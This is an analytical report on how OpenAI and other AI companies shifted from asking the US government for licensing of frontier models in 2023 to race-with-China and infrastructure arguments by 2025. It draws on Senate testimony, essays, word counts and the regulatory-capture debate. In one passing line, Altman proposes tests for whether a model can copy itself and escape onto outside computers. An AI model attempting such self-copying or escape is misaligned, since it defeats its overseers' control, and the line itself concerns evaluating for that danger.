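# Why AI companies moved from calls for oversight to talk of a race with China after 2023

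## The change to be explained and how dates can test its causes

Between 2023 and 2025, the heads of several leading American AI companies changed what they asked of the US government. In May 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, urged senators to license the most powerful AI models. Two years later, he told another Senate panel that a requirement to vet AI systems before release would be "disastrous" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*). Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called the change an about-face (Marcus 2025, *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*). Other executives moved in the same direction, though some went much less far, and in September 2026 several asked for AI development to slow down.

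Commentators have offered at least five explanations. Comparing the dates of executives' statements with the dates of surrounding events can rule out some of them and show that others account for less of the change than claimed, but it will not prove any of them.

### The companies and the two administrations

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought this technology to the general public in late 2022. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace had already left to found Anthropic, which Dario Amodei runs. By December 2025 Anthropic was the fourth most valuable private company in the world, its head of national security told the Senate (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Demis Hassabis leads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. All three build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Meta, the owner of Facebook, competes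 with them under Mark Zuckerberg, and for years it let outsiders download its Llama models freely. Microsoft sells AI through its software and data centres, and its president, Brad Smith, often speaks for it in Washington. Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, designs the chips that most of this work runs on.

Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic. When an investor and a company it funds tell Congress the same thing, the investor may be protecting its stake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

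Two presidents held office during the change. In October 2022 Joe Biden's administration imposed sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, aimed mainly at China. A year later Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. Donald Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. In Paris the next month his vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might only want to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

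The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to stay ahead of China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the argument from 2017 onwards, portrays Biden's officials as being as preoccupied with China as Trump's. Biden's officials tried to cut off Chinese developers' supply of chips, while Trump's set about removing rules at home and spreading American technology abroad. The idea of a race was therefore already present in Washington before the change of president, which at most altered what a company could hope to obtain by invoking it.

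### Oversight rhetoric and race rhetoric

In this report, oversight rhetoric means public statements that stress the dangers of AI and ask government to license, test or audit powerful models. Licensing is the most demanding of these measures because a developer needs government permission to build or release a model above some threshold. An executive can stop supporting licensing but still support testing, so dropping one measure does not necessarily mean abandoning oversight.

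Race rhetoric here means public statements that present AI as a contest between the United States, or democracies, and China, or authoritarian states, and use that contest to justify a policy demand. *RheFrameDetect* (2021), which describes software for finding "competition" language in news articles, has a looser rule, under which any passage about AI counts if it indicates competition between two or more actors. A sentence reporting that the Chinese company iFlyTek often beats Facebook and IBM at speech-processing contests meets that rule, but it is not race rhetoric in the sense used here because it contains no policy demand. A statement can be race rhetoric without mentioning China. In his written testimony of May 2025, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wanted "concrete steps" to ensure that American-led AI "prevails over an authoritarian one", a phrase that does not name China.

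Race rhetoric can be used to argue for regulation as well as against it. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, has a separate term, the "Regulation Sacrifice", for the claim that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. Many who talk of a race make that claim. But export controls on chips are regulation too, and Amodei has argued for tighter ones on the ground that China might otherwise build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls such controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

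Calls for oversight and talk of a race can coexist. In his July 2023 Senate testimony, Amodei warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI and also, as Abiri points out, argued that a pause would hand power to adversaries. By 2025, the balance between the two kinds of rhetoric had changed, as had the demands attached to them.

Whether the United States and China really are in a race is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that they are currently racing towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), but grants that the rhetoric has moved that way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that actors linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. Transformer's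 account leans the same way, but it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two should not count as independent evidence. Transformer also discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic. The dispute can stay open here, because Chinese competition could have influenced an executive as long as he believed in it, or thought that the officials he was addressing did.

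### Three changes with separate dates

Scholars and reporters disagree about when the shift happened. According to Abiri, competitive framing overtook AI policy from 2022 onwards. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 essays, posts and book chapters by seven technology executives and investors, and found the most extreme positions, for and against faith in technology, from late 2023 onwards. Lima-Strong saw a "notable shift in posture" at the May 2025 hearing. They can all be right because they are tracking different things, and the change has at least three parts.

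One part of the change is that AI companies' requests for licensing faded. This is hard to date because companies don't announce that they have stopped asking for something. The best estimate is a range between the last clear request and the first statement that contradicts it, and that range may be wide.

Another change is that the contest with China or with authoritarian states becomes the main argument. The argument appeared early, so the date to look for is when it went from a minor part of a company's case to the main one. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where Altman and Amodei discussed regulation, and found that national rivalry was one of three recurring themes. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke there of "preserving the U.S. lead". Leach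 identifies themes but does not count them, so her study establishes that the argument was present but not how much weight it carried.

The remaining part of the change is that companies ask to be spared particular rules. In March 2025 Google asked for preemption, a federal law or policy that overrides state laws on the same subject, and OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against copyright restrictions. Companies may have resisted particular rules before the supposed turn. Abiri cites a Reuters report from 25 May 2023, nine days after Altman asked the Senate for licensing, that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's rules proved too strict. A company can want regulation in general and still resist the rules being proposed. If that was OpenAI's position all along, this part of the change is smaller than it appears.

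Some companies changed their position less than others. IBM, for example, had no licensing proposal to abandon. Its representative sat next to Altman in May 2023 and asked for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself", as Leach records.

### Five causes and four tests

The proposed causes are these.

- Critics in 2023 accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by an industry's established firms to serve themselves, for example by shutting out smaller rivals, and the charge made the request for licensing embarrassing to repeat.
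- California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, showed the companies what oversight would cost them in practice.
- The companies needed enormous sums for capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply, and a national contest was a good reason for others to help.
- The 2024 election put in power an administration that distrusted talk of AI danger and welcomed talk of American dominance.
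- Chinese developers came close enough to their American rivals, most visibly when the company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, to make the race seem real.

Pérez-Urbina attributes a related turn, from safety towards action and innovation, to a "confluence" of technological, commercial and political forces, including investment, China and Trump's election. That is probably true but a little too safe, because nearly all of these forces push in the same direction within about two years, and an explanation that includes them all cannot be wrong. Four tests help to separate the causes.

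The simplest test is whether a proposed cause came before the change it is meant to explain. Nothing OpenAI published in 2024 can be a response to DeepSeek's R1, which came out in January 2025. The test is easy to apply and can firmly rule out a cause, but it fails when events happen close together. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the day R1 came out, so the date of a statement from the following week can't show which of the two, if either, prompted it.

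A second test is whether the effect grows with the supposed cause. If it doesn't, the supposed cause is probably not the real one. If the need for capital drives race rhetoric, the rhetoric should increase as the sums grow and be most common at the companies that depend most on outside money. This test is weaker than the order of events because some causes have no effect until they pass a threshold, as when a bath fills for twenty minutes and then overflows.

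Comparing companies tests possible causes better than dates alone. Every developer of frontier models lived through the same election and the same launch of R1. If those events were enough to explain the change, the companies should have ended up speaking alike. Where they don't, it makes sense to ask what else differs between them. One difficulty is that the same event can put different pressure on each company. Tighter export controls reduced Nvidia's sales but not Anthropic's, so their quarrel over such controls reveals less about conviction than it might appear to.

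Finally, if the rhetoric reversed while a proposed cause persisted, that cause was not sufficient to produce it. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that American firms chose Chinese models because they were cheap and easy to adapt. A month later, several of the executives who had talked of a race were asking for pacing, the proposal that frontier developers deliberately slow the growth of model capabilities. To the extent that their rhetoric really reversed, Chinese competition cannot have been sufficient to produce it. Competition might still have been necessary, or a newer worry might have outweighed it.

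### What the dates leave open

Companies can act on an event before it happens, since executives employ people to forecast elections and read draft bills. The order test should therefore use the date when executives came to see the event as likely, which for Trump's return could be well before the vote. But if we could assume such expectations without evidence, no date could ever count against a cause. A claim that a company acted in anticipation should come with some evidence of the expectation, such as a statement, a hire or a lobbying campaign.

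Several causes can also work together, and then no single one can be said to have produced the change. A shortage of capital, for example, might have made a company more or less likely to exploit an election. Dates can show that a cause came too late or was not enough alone, but when several causes came in time, dates are little help in judging how much each contributed.

Pérez-Urbina warns that differences between two texts by the same person may reflect the audience and the occasion rather than a change of conviction. This warning applies strongly to the two Senate hearings. A Democratic chairman ran the 2023 session, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), while a Republican chairman called the 2025 session "Winning the AI Race". Witnesses answer senators' questions, so comparing the hearings alone will exaggerate how far Altman moved.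 Essays and policy filings are better evidence because companies have more control over their emphasis.

Motives are even harder to test with dates. Altman's own explanation, given in May 2025, was that learning more about how the world works had made him more afraid that policy would go too far. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed instead that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with "the vibes". Every date in the chronology fits both accounts.

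It therefore helps to ask what role each proposed cause could have played. A trigger sets off a change, so it must happen, or be expected, before the change begins. An amplifier strengthens a change already under way and can account for most of its effect even if it arrives late. A standing condition is present before the change and can exist without it. The change may have needed that condition, but the condition cannot explain why the change began when it did. In a grass fire, the dropped match is the trigger, the wind is an amplifier and the dry grass is a standing condition. One cause may play different roles in different parts of the change, and "Chinese competition" covers more than one cause. American fear of losing to China in AI goes back to 2017, six years before Altman asked for licences, so it is a standing condition. DeepSeek's R1 has a date and could be a trigger or an amplifier,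 depending on what the companies were already saying when it appeared.

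## Dating the change in OpenAI's public statements

Between May 2023 and May 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's case to the US government in two Senate statements, a newspaper essay and several interviews. These texts can be compared on four points: whether he asked for licensing, whether he named China or authoritarian rivals in general, whether he asked government for help with infrastructure (data centres, chips and the power to run them), and whether he opposed particular rules. His answers to senators carry less weight than the texts he wrote himself, but they show how he responded to concrete proposals.

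### May 2023: licences for the strongest models

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the written statement for his first hearing, Altman (2023) called regulation of AI "essential", though he made his requests only near the end, after a long account of OpenAI's products and safety work. He wanted companies that build the most powerful models to have both staff and outside testers test them before release, and to publish the results. To make sure companies did this, he wrote, the government "should consider" some combination of "licensing or registration requirements" for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". He also proposed a standing process for updating the safety standards and asked policymakers to think about licensing "on a global scale".

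The written proposal was cautious. Registration can mean no more than telling the government what you are building, whereas a licence lets the government refuse, and "should consider" leaves the choice open. Altman was much blunter at the hearing. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI models to nuclear power plants, which nobody in America may build without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Hendrix's transcript. He agreed that a new agency should issue the licences and be able to take them away.

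Altman gave the most detailed version to Senator John Kennedy, who asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make. Altman wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted safety standards built on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and audits of the results by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

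Altman set limits on the licensing proposal when he made it. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to make a model, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour or helping to create new biological agents. He did not want to slow small companies, individual researchers or open-source projects, which release their models for anyone to use and alter. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was meant for later models, on the way to artificial general intelligence, and not for those of 2023. The proposal would therefore have constrained OpenAI's future products but not the ones it was then selling.

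Six days after the hearing, Altman and two of his co-founders extended the idea in *Governance of superintelligence*, a short note on OpenAI's website about AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. They suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and exempted smaller and open-source models below a set threshold. Altman had already cited the IAEA to the senators as proof that such an authority was possible.

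The written testimony does not mention China or identify any other rival, and it does not base any demand on competition. It does mention American leadership twice and includes a wish that AI develop "with democratic values in mind", so some elements of the later argument were already present.

Senator Josh Hawley had mentioned China in his opening remarks, but Graham was the first to question Altman about it. He told Altman that the United States would never get regulation right without dealing with "the China part of it". Altman answered that this was why there had to be standards or controls with "global effect", though they need not come from a world organisation. At that point, he treated Chinese research as a reason to extend oversight. He had told Senator Dick Durbin much the same thing earlier, arguing that America's hold over the chip supply chain and the leading companies let it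 set rules that other countries would have to join.

Later in the same hearing, Altman instead cited China as a possible risk of regulation. Senator Peter Welch, who favoured a new agency, asked what dangers it might bring. Altman first answered that it might slow American industry enough for China "or somebody else" to make faster progress. This is the central claim of the later race rhetoric, but Altman made it as a warning about how to design an agency, on the same day that he asked for licences. When Welch went on to say that nobody should build an AI system without a licence, just as nobody builds a reactor without one, Altman called the comparison "a great analogy".

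The senators were more willing to talk in these terms. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the session, opposed a moratorium on AI development partly because "adversaries" were moving ahead. Cory Booker was sure that nobody would pause and said that "this thing is a race". Altman also opposed a pause, but for different reasons. He said that the important thing was to have audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training, and that a fixed six-month pause would leave everyone wondering what to do when it ended.

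When Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, he did not yet ask for help with infrastructure. Yet he said OpenAI had so few GPUs, the chips that run its models, that it would prefer people to use its products less. In his written statement, he presented Microsoft's investment as the source of the capital and supercomputers OpenAI needed.

### July 2024: democratic against authoritarian AI

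A year later Altman still supported oversight of the strongest systems, but in a narrower form. In May 2024, on the *All-In* podcast and at an event at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he backed an international agency for these systems but warned that regulators could go too far. He had already given that warning in his answer to Welch. An international agency is also much further off than a domestic licence, since Congress can't create one by itself.

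The clearest break came on 25 July 2024, when the *Washington Post* published Sam Altman's essay "Who will control the future of AI?". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes his central argument that either the United States and its allies would spread AI and its benefits, or countries and movements that did not share their values would use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. This time he named rivals, citing China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will rule the world. He thought America was ahead, but that its lead was "far from guaranteed".

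The danger Altman described changed along with his tone. In 2023 he told the Senate that his worst fear was that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" would do significant harm to the world. In the essay, he placed the threat abroad. Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* quotes his forecast that authoritarian governments, if they took the lead, would force American companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens and build new cyberweapons. His earlier fear was a reason to restrain the leading developers, but the fear of authoritarian governments is a reason to help the American ones.

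Altman then set out four things that he thought government and industry had to get right.

First, Altman wanted American companies and the government to develop better defences against the theft of training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This proposal fits both calls for oversight and talk of a race with China, since stolen weights are a safety problem whoever steals them. In his 2023 testimony he had described OpenAI's own efforts to protect its models. In 2024 he added the threat of foreign theft and a role for the government.

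He turned next to infrastructure, which he said "is destiny when it comes to AI", a phrase he would use again. He argued that the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cables had kept the United States at the centre of the digital revolution for decades, and that policymakers should therefore help to build far more physical infrastructure, "from data centers to power plants". He made no similar request in his 2023 testimony.

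The third demand, "commercial diplomacy", was for clarity about how the government would apply export controls and foreign-investment rules as countries around the world built data centres. Altman wanted to know which chips, training data and code companies could place in them, but he did not ask for looser or tighter controls. The answer matters both to a company that hopes to sell abroad and to a government that wants to keep advanced chips from China.

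Only the last demand, for global governance, resembles what Altman called for in 2023. He again mentioned the IAEA, as something he had "spoken in the past about", and then offered another possible model, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The US government set up ICANN in 1998 to coordinate the system of internet addresses. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites to check whether states are keeping their promises, but ICANN has no comparable power to inspect anyone. By offering both as possible models, Altman left open whether the new body would oversee AI developers at all.

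Altman's four demands did not include licensing, and none would have required OpenAI to seek permission for anything at home. He also did not attack any particular law. He may have left licensing out because the newspaper essay was short and about something else, but he chose both its subject and the four demands.

In an interview with Axios the day before publication, he complained that he wasn't seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington, and said that state governments had to do more too. He wanted "physical infrastructure" from the states, meaning data centres, power, water and manufacturing, and this seems to have been his first priority. Within a month, OpenAI wrote to oppose California's SB 1047.

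Altman avoided tying the argument to a party. He told Axios that the next president would face "very substantial decisions" about AI and that OpenAI would work with whoever won. He said this more than three months before the election and almost six months before DeepSeek released R1. Ma reports only one related event from before the essay. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board's new safety and security committee. One appointment is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenAI was already moving closer to the national-security establishment when Altman wrote the essay.

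### May 2025: infrastructure and the "disastrous" answer

When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, his written statement did not mention licensing or regulation. In a short paragraph on safety, he wrote that artificial general intelligence would not fulfil its potential "unless it's safe", and that OpenAI therefore tests its models "relentlessly" and leads the industry in transparency. In 2023 he had described such practices at length and said that the government should require them, but this time he asked for no requirement.

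Infrastructure took the place of licensing, and Altman supported it with an argument about scale. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If one step in intelligence takes ten times the resources, the next equal step takes ten times as much again. Altman argued that the spending keeps paying off despite these rising requirements, because the value to society of each equal step grows even faster, at a "super-exponential" rate. He added that the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold a year and that cheaper AI leads to much more use. "Infrastructure is destiny," he wrote, repeating his phrase from ten months before, "and we need a lot more of it." He concluded that the country needed more chips, energy, training data and supercomputers.

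The claim about value is the weak point, because Altman introduced it with "we believe" and gave no evidence. Without that claim, the logarithm is an argument for diminishing returns.

He also tied infrastructure to the political contest. Besides Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project, he described OpenAI for Countries, a scheme in which OpenAI helps other governments build data centres and they invest in Stargate in return. He presented this as a way to make "democratic AI" the global standard. It may be that, but it is also a sales offer, and describing it as "democratic AI" can make a customer's choice of supplier look like a choice of political system.

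As in 2023, the written statement does not mention China. It contrasts American-led AI with an "authoritarian" version but names no country. Altman does not say "China" in Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing either, though he talks about DeepSeek, "somebody else" and the rest of the world. The senators did name China, beginning with the chairman, Ted Cruz, who opened by saying that America "has to beat China in the AI race". Altman had named China once in 2023, when he was asking for licences. His references to China therefore fell between the two hearings, even though more of his case rested on an American victory at the second, so counting them would give the wrong direction for the change.

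The exchange that made the news came about halfway through. Cruz had just called SB 1047 a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the offices where Americans register their cars. He then asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if America followed the European Union and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

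Lima-Strong summarises this as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release, which is slightly too broad. Cruz asked about government approval, and Altman did not object to testing. Later in the hearing, Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Cruz's question was also loaded, since few witnesses will defend a process that the questioner has already called heavy-handed. It concerned AI in general, whereas Altman's 2023 proposal covered only models above a threshold, so someone could reject what Cruz described and still want licences for a handful of the strongest models.

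If that was Altman's view, he did not say so when he had the chance. He said that a competitive AI industry depends on computing, algorithms and data, that rules restricting any of these would send customers to "a better product made from somebody else", and that he was nervous about standards "being set too early". Senator Brian Schatz then gave him another chance, saying that nobody on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval and asking whether Altman thought self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, "some policy is good", but immediately added that he feared policy could go too far. He did not mention the agency or the licence. A licence amounts to government approval before release, and in 2023 he had put it at the top of his list for Kennedy. His two positions do contradict each other, though more narrowly than the word "disastrous" alone suggests.

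His other answers were similar. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set standards for AI, the other three witnesses said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Two years earlier, he had praised NIST's framework for managing AI risks and said that OpenAI was working out how to apply it. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach to regulation made sense, and he told another senator that "of course" there would be rules. He seemed comfortable with the idea of guardrails but much less comfortable with most of the mechanisms senators described.

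Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be "quite bad", and he asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch". At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant but that one federal approach "sounds great". At the 2023 hearing, Gary Marcus, not Altman, had raised the difficulty of training separate models for Missouri and California.

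Altman's estimate of how powerful AI would become had not changed much. He wrote that OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence within Trump's term. When Senator John Fetterman asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI will begin to improve itself faster than people can follow, Altman said that the tools would do things "we can't quite wrap our heads around" and called for "humility and some caution". In 2023 he had said a licensing agency was needed because such systems were approaching. By 2025 he thought they were nearer, but he no longer drew that conclusion.

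### What word counts can add

Counting words across everything a company publishes avoids the suspicion that a few prominent texts were picked to fit a conclusion, though it brings other problems. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", into single concepts and counted each concept by year. These are some of their figures for the website articles.

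| Concept | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

OpenAI kept talking about safety. It used the word far more often in 2024, the year of the *Washington Post* essay, than in 2023, the year of the licensing request, and in the first seven months of 2025 it still used the word much more often per month than in 2023. These are raw totals, so part of the rise may only mean that OpenAI published more or longer articles. Even so, they don't fit well with the idea that OpenAI simply replaced talk of safety with talk of China.

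Wilfley and colleagues found that by mid-2025 "safety" often appeared in phrases such as "safety check" and "safety testing", which describe a company's own procedures. A company can use such phrases often without asking the government for anything.

The word "governance" is closer to the subject of licensing, and its count falls. Comparing it with the table's count of safety words partly adjusts for how much OpenAI published. For every hundred uses of those words, OpenAI used "governance" about nine times in 2023, fewer than three times in 2024 and fewer than twice in 2025. The drop is consistent with fading interest in public oversight, but the counts are so small that a few articles could account for most of it. The word can also refer to how OpenAI itself is run, which was a prominent issue in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

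The study cannot show when OpenAI turned towards race rhetoric, because its published counts do not cover China, licensing or data centres. Its corpus also leaves out the *Washington Post* essay and all of Altman's oral testimony to senators.

### A date for each part of the change

The table below applies the four questions to the main texts. It includes OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 and its filing for the Trump administration's AI plan, both of which set out the company's position on state laws.

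| Date | Text | Licensing | Rivals | Infrastructure | Particular rules opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Written Senate testimony | Asks for "licensing or registration" above a threshold | None named; US leadership only | No request | None |
| 16 May 2023 | Answers to senators | Wants an agency that can grant and withdraw licences | China, once, as a reason not to slow US industry | No request | A fixed six-month pause |
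| 22 May 2023 | Note on superintelligence | International authority; smaller and open-source models exempt | None named | No request | None |
| 25 July 2024 | *Washington Post* essay | Not among the four demands; a global body of uncertain powers | Authoritarian governments, with Russia and China as examples | Data centres and power plants | None |
| August 2024 | Letter on SB 1047 | No; prefers federal rules to state ones | Argues from US competitiveness | No request | SB 1047 |
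| March 2025 | Filing for the administration's AI plan | No | China | Yes | State AI laws; limits on using copyrighted material |
| 8 May 2025 | Written Senate testimony | No | "Authoritarian" AI; China not named | Yes, as the main need | None |
| 8 May 2025 | Answers to senators | Calls "prior approval" by government "disastrous" | DeepSeek; China not named | Yes | Government approval before release; differing state laws |

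In these texts, the request for licensing faded some time between May 2023, when Altman last clearly asked for a domestic licence, and 8 May 2025, when he first contradicted that request. By May 2024 he was speaking of an international agency, and in July 2024 he listed four priorities without including a licence, so the request had probably lapsed by then. That inference relies on what he left out, though, so it will be hard to test any explanation that requires the fading to start in a particular month.

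OpenAI had made the contest with authoritarian states its main argument by 25 July 2024, the date of Altman's essay. This is the firmest of the three dates, because Altman wrote the essay himself and organised all of it around that contest. The shift may have begun earlier, since he had made the argument briefly at the first hearing. It cannot have begun with the May 2025 testimony, which mostly repeats the essay.

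OpenAI's resistance to particular rules has no single starting date. If the Reuters report that Abiri cites is right, OpenAI threatened to leave the European Union over its AI rules within days of asking the Senate to require licences for AI. In the United States, it opposed one state bill in August 2024 and asked for relief from state AI laws in general in March 2025.

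## The 2023 accusation of regulatory capture

Within two weeks of Altman's first Senate hearing, critics were arguing that he had asked for licences to protect OpenAI from competitors. The accusation came before his requests for licensing faded, so it could have contributed to that change. It is harder to show that the accusation changed what AI companies said, partly because Altman had offered an answer to it before most of his critics made it.

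### How a licence can protect the firms that ask for it

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that regulation usually ends up serving the industry it covers. Established firms can gain from a rule that costs them money if it costs their competitors more. A licence may work this way because tests, audits and lawyers cost roughly the same whether the applicant has a hundred million customers or none.

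The following numbers are invented. A startup and a large firm each want to release a new model. A licence costs $20 million for any applicant, and the regulator approves three in four applications.

| | Startup | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model if released | $100 million | $2,000 million |
| Cost of developing it | $60 million | $500 million |
| Expected profit without licensing | $40 million | $1,500 million |
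| Expected profit with licensing | –$5 million | $980 million |

Both projects are worth starting without licensing, but with it the startup should expect to lose money, and its investors will probably go elsewhere. In *The thing about AI I am worried about*, a response to Altman's proposal, the economist Joshua Gans wrote that the risk and delay would have a "chilling effect on entry", and that startups might have to meet criteria that established firms had influenced. Developers who give their models away are even worse off, since they have no sales to pay for the licence.

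The large firm's expected profit also falls, by $520 million, almost entirely because of the one-in-four chance that the regulator refuses a licence. The firm would want licensing only if it gained more than that from having fewer competitors, or if it expected the regulator to approve its own models almost automatically. If approval were certain, the licence would cost it $20 million. Whether the accusation holds therefore depends on who writes the criteria as well as on the fixed cost.

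The effect of licensing also depends on the threshold. If licensing covered only models that cost more than $100 million to develop, the startup in the example would be exempt and could again expect its $40 million. Altman had proposed a broadly similar exemption. Such an exemption doesn't fully remove the problem, because a successful startup would reach the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and a large open model such as Meta's Llama might one day exceed it.

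*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, gives a reason to expect capture in AI. Policymakers who know little about a technology turn for help to people who know more, and in AI those people often work for the dominant companies. But the technology industry's record counts somewhat against the accusation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet it grants that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Large firms have more often used existing rules to their advantage. Altman's request was unusual enough for Senator Durbin to remark on it at the hearing, where he summarised the companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

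### From May to October 2023

Developers of open models were worried from the start. On the day of the hearing, Stability AI, which releases such models, sent the Senate a paper on their importance for competition, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2023). A leaked Google memo had recently warned that the leading companies had no "moat", or lasting protection, against open-source competitors. A week after the hearing, Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* connected the memo to Altman's testimony and concluded that he wanted Congress to provide the moat. On 27 May, The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) brought the accusation to a much larger readership.

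The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected to the exemption in OpenAI's superintelligence note, which spared models below a capability threshold from licences and audits. She quoted the passage in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*. She thought the exemption would free most AI products from ordinary checks on quality and honesty, while OpenAI's nearest competitors would face a burden that OpenAI, already in the lead, could easily bear.

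Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, made the best-known version of the accusation in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023. The essay borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money as a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He believed that the bootleggers usually win, and his example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks then grew much larger.

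Andreessen argued that the bootleggers would use the Baptists as cover even if the Baptists were right. If so, the accusation could be true whether or not AI is dangerous, and he spent much of the essay arguing separately that it is safe. He wanted to influence officials as well as the industry. *Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

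Another venture capitalist, Bill Gurley, made the accusation in September at a conference in Los Angeles, where he had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" His main example was Tropos Networks, a company he had invested in. It had hoped to help cities provide free wireless internet, until Verizon and Comcast lobbied for Pennsylvania laws that protected them from this competition. Gurley then showed a headline about Altman's testimony and accused the leading AI companies of spreading a negative message about open source because it was their biggest threat. Mollman (2023), in *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*, pointed out that venture capitalists might also profit if the startups they fund can challenge the leaders.

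In late October, two prominent AI researchers made the accusation. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory, told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to shut down competition. He wrote in his newsletter that his greatest fear was that exaggerated risks would help lobbyists win rules that "suppress open-source and crush innovation". Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes a post in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

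Ng and LeCun disagreed somewhat about the leaders' motives. According to VentureBeat, LeCun said that he had not used the word "lying" and that some of the leaders were "genuinely worried", though wrong. Meta, his employer, had an interest in the outcome because it hoped other companies would build on its open models. But The Decoder argued in *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* that a researcher of his standing could work almost anywhere and was probably saying what he believed.

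### The replies

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. Given his position, his denial could carry little weight. Geoffrey Hinton was better placed to reply. He had shared computing's Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and he had left Google in May to speak freely about AI's dangers. A week before the exchange, he and Bengio had joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither man was running a company that licences would protect, so their concern shows that people could fear AI without hoping to profit from regulation, although it doesn't show what Altman's reasons were.

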